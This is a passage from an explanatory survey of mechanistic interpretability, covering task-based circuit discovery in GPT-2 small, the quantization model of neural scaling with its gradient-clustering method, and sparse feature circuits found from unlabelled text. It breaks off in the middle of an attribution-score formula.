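# Finding mechanisms in language models without choosing a task first

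## Why circuit discovery starts from a chosen task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces the procedures inside a language model, so researchers have to recover them from millions or billions of numbers. Much of the field studies one behaviour at a time. A researcher picks something that a model does, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and searches the network for the components responsible. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims produces the behaviour.

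A smaller group of researchers looks for mechanisms without choosing a task first. They start from broad text, or from the model's gradients, training history or weights, and see which mechanisms they find. A mechanism here is a part of the model's computation that does one job, though what counts as one job is disputed. Their approach only makes sense in comparison with the ordinary method of starting from a task, which has good reasons behind it but also serious gaps.

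### What a language model computes

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a score called a logit to every token that might come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A sample is one next token together with the text before it. The per-token loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

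Training lowers a model's average loss over a very large body of text. It uses the gradient, which lists how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers can also take gradients with respect to activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on a particular text.

Most of the early circuit work used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions by copying a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Both read from a running total called the residual stream and add their output back to it, so each component's input is the sum of what earlier components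 wrote. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Heads and layers are convenient nodes, but a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in its activations and each active only rarely. These directions are called features, and researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a wide hidden layer in which only a few units may be active at once. The reconstruction is imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations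 with the output of a 16-million-unit autoencoder raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### One circuit, step by step

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to get this right is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the components of GPT-2 small that do something similar.

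To find out, the researcher writes a second prompt that differs in one detail. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name occurs twice in this prompt, and "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The two prompts form a contrastive pair. They share the store, the apple and the grammar, so any difference between the model's two runs should relate to the repeated name.

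The test is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks into three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the original prompt and stores all its activations, then does the same with the altered prompt. The third run uses the original prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the one from the altered run. If "Mary" is no longer more likely than "John", that component carried information about the repeated name. If the prediction doesn't change, either the component was unnecessary or another one made up for its loss. Patching is a form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt to see what the component contributed.

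Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, and it removes every edge whose loss changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. The trouble is cost, since, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out, every measurement takes another run of the model. The cheaper route is an attribution score, an estimate of what ablating an edge would do. For an edge from node u to node v:

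score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of a loss with respect to the input of v. The first factor measures how much the signal on the edge would change, and the second measures how sensitive the loss is to changes at that point. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every edge. But this is a linear estimate, and it is inaccurate where the loss is flat at the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over five points between the two prompts, a variant called EAP-IG. The researcher then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

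Before the averaging, each prompt has its own list of scores, so one can compare prompts by their lists. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists point in the same direction, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The k-means algorithm sorts lists into k groups. It assigns each list to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Spectral clustering builds a matrix from the pairwise similarities between lists and uses its eigenvectors to find closely connected groups of any shape.

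Wang and colleagues searched mostly by hand, before these shortcuts existed, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from that name, and another class, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output.

### What the researcher supplies

None of this runs without three ingredients that come from a person: a dataset, contrastive pairs and a metric.

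The dataset is a collection of prompts that show the behaviour. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Each edge's score is an average over the prompts, so an edge that matters a great deal on a handful of them and not at all on the rest gets a low score. Averaging also assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task.

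Contrastive pairs supply the z′ in the formula. Whatever the two prompts have in common largely cancels in z′ − z, so an edge that carries only grammar scores close to zero. This is useful, but it also makes the circuit depend on the choice of pair. For the indirect-object case, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers should ablate with zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. They should use averages over similar sentences if they take it as given that a name comes next and want to know how the model arrives at the right one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, agree that the altered input defines the task "to a large extent".

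The metric reduces the model's output, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, to one number. The researcher uses this number, with its sign reversed, as the loss L. For indirect objects, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, however, because the model also assigns probability to every other token in the vocabulary. A circuit that explains how the model chooses between the two names therefore does not necessarily explain the probability it gives the right one.

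### Checking the result

Having found a circuit C in the full model G, the researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Rai and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the metric and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Take some invented numbers. The full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model still has 0.5, and the circuit alone reaches 2.9. Its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what there was to recover. The score can leave the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that reached 3.8 would score 1.1, which can happen when the ablation removes components that work against the right answer, and one that managed only 0.2 would score −0.1.

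The circuit of Wang and colleagues falls 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87%. They do not subtract a baseline, but this makes little difference if the baseline is near zero. The percentage depends on how the ablation is done. The median score rose well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, and it fell when they ablated at every token position. Scores also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. On a copying task, Makou and colleagues found that a common shortcut, keeping all the outgoing connections of each chosen component rather than only the chosen ones, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

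High faithfulness also does not mean that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all their name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that had not been active in this role took over the copying.

### What a chosen task leaves out

The method's most basic limitation is that it finds mechanisms only for behaviours that somebody thought to test. In a review that sets out an agenda for the field, Sharkey and colleagues object that circuits have so far depended on "tasks defined by humans", and suggest that it may be worth learning the division into tasks from the model instead. They make a similar complaint about probes, which are classifiers that detect a given concept from a model's activations, because a probe can find only a concept that the researcher was already looking for. There is no particular reason to expect a network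 trained to predict text to divide its work in ways that people find natural. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Induction heads are a more encouraging case. These attention heads complete repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) observes that their function is closely tied to token sequences rather than to an abstract human category. He suggests looking for other mechanisms with this property.

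Circuit discovery also takes manual work, which has to be repeated for each new behaviour. ACDC automates one of the three steps in the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe. A researcher still has to choose the behaviour, build the dataset, decide how finely to divide the model and, once the algorithm has returned a subgraph, explain what its parts do. Sharkey and colleagues describe this last stage as a loop of guesses and custom experiments that relies on the researcher's intuition.

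Partly for this reason, researchers return to the same few tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives three reasons for using indirect objects again: the answer is a single token and easy to score, the template varies along controlled dimensions, and there is earlier work to compare with. These are sensible reasons for a single experiment, but when a whole field chooses its tasks this way, the result is what Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", after the man who searches for his keys where the light is best. They add that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, so the successes probably make the general problem look easier than it is.

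The most serious problem is that the procedure doesn't show how much of the model it has covered. A researcher with faithful circuits for fifty tasks can't tell whether they account for half of what the model does or a millionth, because there is no list of all its behaviours to compare against. Counting attention heads doesn't help either, since a head that moves names in one sentence may do something quite different in the next.

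Starting from a chosen task is more of a limitation for some purposes than for others. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for a single kind of behaviour may only require understanding the model on a narrow range of text. But some people hope to show, for instance, that a model contains no mechanism relating to bioweapons. That would require a full inventory of the model's mechanisms, which finding circuits for chosen tasks does not provide.

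### What a chosen task makes possible

Conmy and colleagues argue for starting from a clearly defined behaviour because the resulting circuit is easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits found for a vague one. Researchers had by then explained some very small models on their entire training distribution, but Conmy and colleagues considered this "currently intractable" for language models. Wang and colleagues compare their narrow example to a model organism in biology, a species studied closely in the hope that much of what is learned will apply to other species.

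A task makes a claim about a mechanism testable. If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this on prompts in which Mary and John go to the store and John then gives a gift to Mary, whose name the model has to supply. Between the trip and the gift they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names had occurred twice. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. A prediction like this needs a right answer and a wrong one, and the task provides both. A method that returns an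 unlabelled group of components provides neither, so its results have to be tested another way.

### Three degrees of independence

"Task-agnostic" can mean several things, depending on how much of the researcher's contribution a method does without.

In the mildest version of discovery without a chosen task, the researcher feeds in ordinary text without specifying which behaviour to look for, then names whatever the method finds. The method may still need contrastive pairs, but the researcher writes them after there is a group of samples to write them for.

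A stronger version also drops the contrastive pairs. Ablation then has to use zeros or averages, or the method has to work from gradients or activations without replacing anything. Without a matched prompt, nothing cancels out the grammar and everything else that the task has in common with other text. Mueller and colleagues tested one technique that doesn't use pairs, information flow routes, which keeps an edge if the output at one end closely resembles the input at the other. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, its circuits had an error of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is perfect, against 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.75 for random circuits. The comparison is not quite fair, since the benchmark ablates with altered prompts and so favours methods that use them. The test also shows that a method can do without pairs and still be run on a chosen task, since the prompts given to information flow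 routes were for a task that a person had named.

The strictest version of task-free discovery also avoids selecting text, since even broad text is a selection. Sparse autoencoders need neither a named behaviour nor pairs of prompts, but their features depend on the text they are trained on. Sharkey and colleagues report that those trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. A method without this dependence would have to find mechanisms from the weights, which do not change with the input. Even then, the obvious way to test whether part of the weights does anything is to run the model on text that someone has chosen.

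## Clustering gradients into skills: the quanta method

Scaling laws describe a smooth, predictable fall in a language model's average loss as developers add parameters, training text or training steps. Individual abilities, however, often appear quite suddenly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both by supposing that models learn in small, discrete pieces, which they call quanta after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill.

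If a model consists of quanta, then understanding it means listing them. Michaud and colleagues also proposed a method for finding quanta, which groups samples of ordinary text by the gradient of the model's loss on each sample. The method doesn't require a named behaviour or contrastive pairs, and much of the later work on task-agnostic discovery builds on or responds to it.

### From skills to a scaling law

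The quantization hypothesis has three parts. The first is that predicting text breaks down into a countable set of quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger model simply gets further down the list. The third is that the frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law. The k-th quantum on the list helps on a randomly chosen sample with probability

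p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The positive number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose that every sample depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the sample from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a · (p_1 + … + p_n) + b · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

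Only the quanta that the model has not learned keep the loss above a. Their total frequency is roughly proportional to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α / α, so the gap L_n − a shrinks in proportion to n^−α. Learning a new quantum causes a sudden drop in loss on the samples that need it, but these are such a small share of all text that the average loss looks smooth. Other assumptions about a and b give the same law or a close approximation, in one case with an extra logarithmic term.

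Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters, and the loss gap shrinks with model size with the same exponent α. They measured this exponent on Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, using about 10 million tokens of test text. The six smallest models gave α ≈ 0.083. The seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters outside its embeddings, did not fit the curve.

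An exponent this small implies a very long list of quanta. By the formula, halving the loss gap would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. The 400 most common quanta would cover about 42% of samples, and the first million would still leave out about 30%. So even if the hypothesis is right, a complete inventory of a language model's mechanisms may be out of reach. Researchers could still say how much of the text a partial inventory covers, which they can't do with circuits for chosen tasks.

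However, the scaling law is poor evidence for quanta, because other models also produce power laws. Michaud and colleagues cite several, including one that derives power laws from the dimension of the data and involves no discrete skills. Better evidence would have to come from inside a trained network.

### How the clustering works

Michaud and colleagues call their method Quanta Discovery from Gradients, or QDG. It has five steps:

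1. For each sample, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's weights. This gives one long list of numbers per sample, with an entry for every weight.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply every two normalised gradients entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is their cosine similarity c.
4. Convert each cosine to an affinity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. This turns the range from −1 to 1 into a range from 0 to 1.
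5. Run spectral clustering on the table of affinities, with the number of clusters fixed in advance.

In practice, the quanta method uses only the gradients for weights inside the attention and MLP layers. It leaves out the embedding and unembedding, which translate tokens into activations and activations into logits respectively, because their gradients may carry more information about the input and output than about the computation in between. It also leaves out the normalisation layers, whose gradients were less informative in toy experiments.

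Take a model with only three weights and three samples with these gradients:

g₁ = (3, 4, 0), g₂ = (8, 6, 0), g₃ = (0, 0, 2)

Their lengths are 5, 10 and 2, so the normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine between the first two is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Its arccosine is about 0.284, which gives an affinity of 1 − 0.284/3.142 ≈ 0.91. The third gradient is orthogonal to the other two, so its cosine with each of them is 0. The arccosine of 0 is π/2, which gives an affinity of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Only gradients that point in exactly opposite directions have an affinity of 0.

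The baseline affinity of about 0.5 does no harm with three samples and two clusters, and the first two samples end up together. It matters more with thousands of samples. Spectral clustering treats affinities as the strengths of connections in a graph, so every sample has a connection of about 0.5 to every unrelated one. Suppose 25 samples among 10,000 are all as similar to one another as g₁ and g₂. One member's connections to the other 24 add up to about 22, while its connections to the 9,975 unrelated samples add up to nearly 5,000. If unrelated samples had an affinity of 0, the group would be a separate piece of the graph and easy to find at any size, but with a baseline of 0.5 it is only a slightly denser part of the graph. Large groups stand out more than small ones, so the method probably misses rare skills more easily than common ones.

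### Why gradients might reveal a shared mechanism

Michaud and colleagues give an intuitive argument for using gradients. If a model uses the same module on two samples, the gradients for that module's weights may be large and similar, while those for irrelevant weights are close to zero. If it uses different modules, the gradients may not overlap. The researchers call gradient similarity a crude "proxy" for similarity of mechanism.

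A single layer illustrates what the proxy measures. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. At one token position, the gradient for the matrix consists of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of x. The cosine between two such gradients is therefore the cosine between the two δ's times the cosine between the two x's, so it is high only when both the δ's and the x's align. If two samples produce similar inputs to the layer but unrelated changes to its output would reduce their losses, the product is zero.

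Gradient similarity also has a meaning for training. A small training step on one sample changes the loss on another by roughly the negative of the step size times the dot product of their gradients. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, use this relation, with the average gradient over all the data in place of a single sample's, to work out which skills a network learns first. So two samples in the same QDG cluster are samples on which the model would improve together. This is what one would expect if they shared a mechanism. (The same dot products have a formal relation to susceptibilities, a later measure of how components respond when one sample gets more weight in the data.)

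But samples can improve together without sharing a mechanism, or the reverse. Samples with the same correct token can have similar gradients even if the model predicts that token in different ways. The gradient at the output is the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so backpropagation starts from a similar gradient whenever the correct token is the same. Leaving out the unembedding gradients does not prevent this, because the output gradient still passes back through the unembedding to every earlier layer.

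Conversely, one mechanism can produce dissimilar gradients when it handles different content. Induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, are probably the best-understood mechanism in language models. In early experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that QDG did not group induction samples well, probably because a head that copies "cat" in one text and "seven" in another has different inputs and errors, even though it does the same job. They removed such samples from the main experiment, partly because QDG grouped them poorly and partly because they are so common. This failure is worrying because induction is one of the few cases in which researchers know in advance that many samples share a mechanism.

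A gradient also measures how changing the weights would change the loss, which does not always show which weights produced the prediction. Weights that produce a near-perfect prediction can have a gradient close to zero. Dividing each gradient by its length then gives these small gradients as much influence on the clustering as large ones.

### What the clusters contain

For the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They used 10,000 samples from the test set of The Pile, a large collection of English text and code. On each sample, the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability of more than 90%. To exclude induction, they left out samples in which the last two tokens and the correct one had appeared together earlier in the text. Computing the similarities took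 a few hours on one A100 graphics processor. The 10,000 samples form about 50 million pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the method does not extend easily to larger collections.

The number of clusters was set to 400, so the average cluster has 25 samples. One cluster contains number sequences that the model has to continue by adding one. The correct tokens are different numbers in different documents, so a shared output token cannot explain the grouping.

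In most other clusters, the samples usually have the same correct token, so QDG may be sorting text by output and revealing little about what happens inside the model. Michaud and colleagues reply that when they inspected the clusters by hand, the samples usually shared a coherent reason for predicting the token as well as the token itself. In a second experiment, on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consists of "time" after "Once upon a". Others contain commas after phrases such as "A few moments later" and opening quotation marks before someone speaks. A more interesting cluster contains nouns that had appeared earlier in the story.

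The reply is partly convincing, but inspection by hand is a weak test. People easily see patterns in small groups of similar sentences, and a confident prediction usually has an obvious reason. A stronger test would compare the clusters with groups formed without gradients, for instance samples with the same correct token and similar preceding words. If readers found those groups just as coherent, the gradients would be adding little.

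Michaud and colleagues describe "many, though not all" of the clusters as coherent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites the same work but says that the quanta it finds often do not correspond to interpretable skills. A cluster that makes no sense to a reader is hard to judge. It could be a mistake by the algorithm, or a real skill that people have no word for. Finding such skills is one of the reasons for not starting from a chosen task.

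### What the cluster sizes can show

The hypothesis also predicts how cluster sizes are distributed. If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size should reflect how often that quantum is useful. Plotting cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should then give a line with slope −(α+1), which is about −1.08 using α = 0.083 from the scaling law.

Michaud and colleagues had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so they drew this curve for many choices and measured the slope of the outer envelope between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. The prediction lies within that margin of error, but they call the match very rough.

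This is a weak test of how skills relate to scaling. The scaling law depends on α, and the measured slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, almost three times the 0.08 implied by the expected slope of −1.08. With an uncertainty of 0.2 in both directions, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the loss gap would take about five times as many quanta if α is 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it is 0.04.

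The method also gives the wrong slope when the true slope is known. Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem they built from 500 separate skills with a slope of −1.4. The clusters gave a slope of about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between the measured and predicted slopes in the language model. In a separate simulation with artificial gradients, errors were around 0.2.

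Word frequencies in ordinary text also follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, with a slope close to −1. The samples in most clusters share one output token, so cluster sizes could follow a similar line simply because some tokens are more common than others. The clusters at the far end of the measured range are also tiny. A curve that reaches rank 1,000 needs at least 1,000 clusters, which leaves an average of at most ten samples in each.

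### Easy tokens and single skills

QDG assigns each sample to exactly one cluster, which assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such samples monogenic, the genetics term for traits that depend on a single gene. They call samples that depend on several quanta polygenic.

To see whether monogenic or polygenic tokens are more common, they compared the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models. The loss on a monogenic token should drop once, at the model size where the relevant quantum first appears. Some tokens behaved this way, but on most the loss improved at several sizes. This suggests that most tokens are polygenic, and they accept that the assumption behind the clustering is "likely unrealistic".

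A polygenic sample can be put in the wrong cluster, and it can also distort the clusters themselves. Suppose two skills have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third sample uses both, with gradient (1, 1). Its cosine with each skill's gradient is about 0.71, which gives it an affinity of 0.75 to both groups, while the groups have an affinity of only 0.5 to each other. Enough of these samples link the two groups into one cluster, or form a separate cluster of their own.

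Michaud and colleagues restricted the method to easy tokens partly to avoid this problem. They reasoned that when a model predicts a token badly, there may be no mechanism to find. They also had an intuition that samples with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic, but a model can be confident because several mechanisms favour the same token. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, where other heads took over when they removed the ones that normally copied the name.

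The restriction also excludes most of the loss that the scaling law describes. Losses near zero are by far the most common in the Pythia models, but they add very little to the average. Most of the average comes from much harder tokens, with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The cluster sizes are therefore predicted from a curve that hard tokens dominate, while the clusters contain only easy ones. The skills that larger models gain are likely to be among those that a 19-million-parameter model doesn't yet have.

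### Learned or not learned

Michaud and colleagues assume that everything a model learns is discrete, and call this "probably our riskiest assumption." Later work gives the assumption some support. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found groups of samples whose loss drops abruptly during training while the overall curve stays smooth. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on a million tokens in context during training and fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to each drop. Fifty examples from ten successive stages of training each show the loss dropping within a limited period, at widely different times.

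These results weaken the case that learning is smooth at every scale. But the fifty examples came from tokens with an especially strong signal, which are the most likely to show a clear step. A sigmoid can also be shallow, so a good fit does not by itself mean that the change was sudden.

A sudden drop in the loss may also follow a gradual change inside the model. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built internal features that had no visible effect on the loss, then suddenly learned to do the whole task. If this is common, most of a mechanism would already exist just before the loss drops, so "learned or not learned" would describe the model's performance better than its mechanisms.

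The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it can accommodate almost any loss curve. A token is called monogenic if its loss falls in one step and polygenic if its loss falls gradually, which is explained by many quanta that the model learned at different times. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they trained only one model of each size. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a drop occurs at the same model size each time.

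### Skills that depend on one another

In the original model, the quanta are independent, and the order in which a network learns them depends only on their frequency. Michaud and colleagues already suspected that a hierarchy would be more realistic. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with small networks and strings of random bits. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. In a combined task, it had to do the same for all sixteen bits.

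When the training data contained all five tasks in equal proportion, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion samples, but none of the 40 trained only on the combined task did. Examples of the combined task were five times as frequent in the second group's data, so if only frequency mattered, that group should have done better. The first group probably succeeded more often because its networks could learn the simple tasks first and then combine the answers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task "fairly contrived" and are unsure whether effects this strong occur in real data.

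How a skill's frequency affects its learning time is also in doubt. The original model assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, so loss falls as a power law in training steps with exponent α/(α+1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts that skills are discrete, but points out that this relation between frequency and learning time holds only for stochastic gradient descent, the plain form of training in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. In its alternative, the Domino model, skills are learned one after another at a steady rate, which makes the exponent α.

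For the artificial problem with 500 skills, where α was 0.4 and the optimiser was Adam, which rescales the steps, the original model predicted an exponent of 0.29 and the Domino model predicted 0.4. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45 in 2023, which is closer to the Domino prediction. In the Pythia models, though, they measured between 0.037 and 0.06, below the predictions of both the original model (0.077) and the Domino model (0.083).

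Minniti and colleagues keep the discrete quanta but change the rule for the order in which they are learned. They take the time needed to learn a quantum to be proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. In their example, a network has to compute x⁸, and it may be much easier to learn squaring first and then apply it repeatedly, even if every example needs x⁸. The quanta form a partial order, in which some can't be learned until others are in place.

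They also show that a power law can arise from such an order, if quanta become more numerous and rarer with depth at the right relative rates. This is a limited advance on the original hypothesis, which assumed the power law directly. The number of quanta down to a given depth is roughly the rank of a quantum at that depth, so assuming the right rates is much like assuming the power law.

In one experiment, which used only three random seeds, they built pairs of artificial tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to its "parent". When the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. When the child tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by direct routes that bypassed the parents. The functions the networks had to learn were the same in both cases. If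 this carries over to language models, the list of quanta depends on the training data as well as on the skills, and an inventory for one model might not apply to another with the same abilities.

### Where a skill is located

Defining a quantum as an indivisible module implies both that a model gains the skill all at once and that it has a separate part for that skill. The first could be true without the second. To investigate this, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and their combination. They then tried to keep one combination and remove the other. They deleted neurons one by one, starting with those that mattered least for the combination they wanted to keep, and briefly retrained the remaining network on that combination.

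Even after the researchers deleted as many neurons as the wanted skill could spare, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill. The degree of entanglement varied widely between random seeds, and in some networks the two skills could be separated cleanly. Extra training with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons to zero made the separation much more reliable, but it changes the network being studied.

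QDG can separate two skills even if they share every neuron, because it compares gradients across all the weights it uses, and the skills' gradients can still point in different directions. However, a cluster is a list of text samples, so it does not identify which components to ablate to check the mechanism behind it. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues offered their clusters as examples of skills that others could study, and did not claim to have explained how the model carries them out. A larger gradient clustering study in 2024 looked for the circuits behind the clusters.

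## From clusters of text to thousands of unlabelled circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study to find circuits from raw text without a person naming a behaviour. Its pipeline sorts samples of ordinary text into clusters, treats each cluster as a task, and searches for the circuit behind it. This produced thousands of circuits, most of which the researchers published without labels.

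Marks and colleagues used the same small model as the quanta method, called Pythia-70M for its total parameter count, and Michaud worked on both projects. The nodes of their circuits are features from sparse autoencoders rather than the attention heads and MLP layers of earlier circuits. The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so the researchers gave each one an extra error node that carries the missing part. The features and the error node add up exactly to the original activation, so the circuit can include everything the model computes, although part of it can't be interpreted.

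### Selecting and comparing samples

Marks and colleagues took their samples from The Pile and kept only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, as in the quanta experiment, or in some cases below 0.3 nats (a probability above 74%). They also removed a sample if its last context token and the correct token had appeared side by side earlier in the text. This is stricter than the three-token rule in the quanta experiment, since every repeated triple contains a repeated pair, but it still lets through cases where the model copies an earlier token and then changes it.

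They tried five kinds of input for the clustering:

- dense activations, the model's ordinary internal numbers
- sparse activations, which show how active each autoencoder feature is
- dense effects, which estimate how the loss would change if an ordinary activation were zero
- sparse effects, the same estimate for autoencoder features
- gradients with respect to the weights, as in the original quanta method

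Activations reflect everything the model represents about a text, including much that is irrelevant to the next token. Two passages about football could have similar activations even if the model predicts a comma in one and a surname in the other. Effects weight each activation by its influence on the correct answer, so they should be closer to what we mean by a mechanism. But Marks and colleagues do not rank the five inputs, and it is hard to see how they could have without known mechanisms to recover.

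For the activations and effects, they ran spectral clustering on 8,192 samples, which form about 34 million pairs. They chose the number of clusters that maximized how many contained more than one context. Too few clusters would leave little to count, while too many would leave most with a single sample. This rule is practical, but there is no reason it should give the true number of mechanisms.

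For the gradients, Marks and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples. These form 5 billion pairs, too many for spectral clustering, so they used k-means, which compares each sample only with the cluster centres. Each gradient has about 19 million entries, so they used a random projection to reduce it to 30,000 numbers.

Each of the 30,000 new numbers is a sum of randomly selected gradient entries, each given a random plus or minus sign. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (8, 6) have a dot product of 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. If both entries get the same sign, the two gradients become 7 and 14, with a product of 98. If the signs differ, they become −1 and 2, with a product of −2. The average of 98 and −2 is 48, the original dot product. The product from any one sum includes extra terms that multiply one weight's entry by another's, but these are as likely to be negative as positive, so they nearly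 cancel over thousands of sums. With 30,000 sums, the typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1/√30,000, or 0.006, as long as no single weight dominates the gradient. Strong similarities therefore barely change, but very weak ones can't be distinguished from noise.

### A circuit without a second prompt

A cluster of web text has no contrastive pairs, so there is no altered prompt to supply z′ in the attribution score (z′ − z) · ∇L. Marks and colleagues set z′ to zero and use the loss on the correct token, which gives

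score = −z · ∇L, with L = −log P(correct token)

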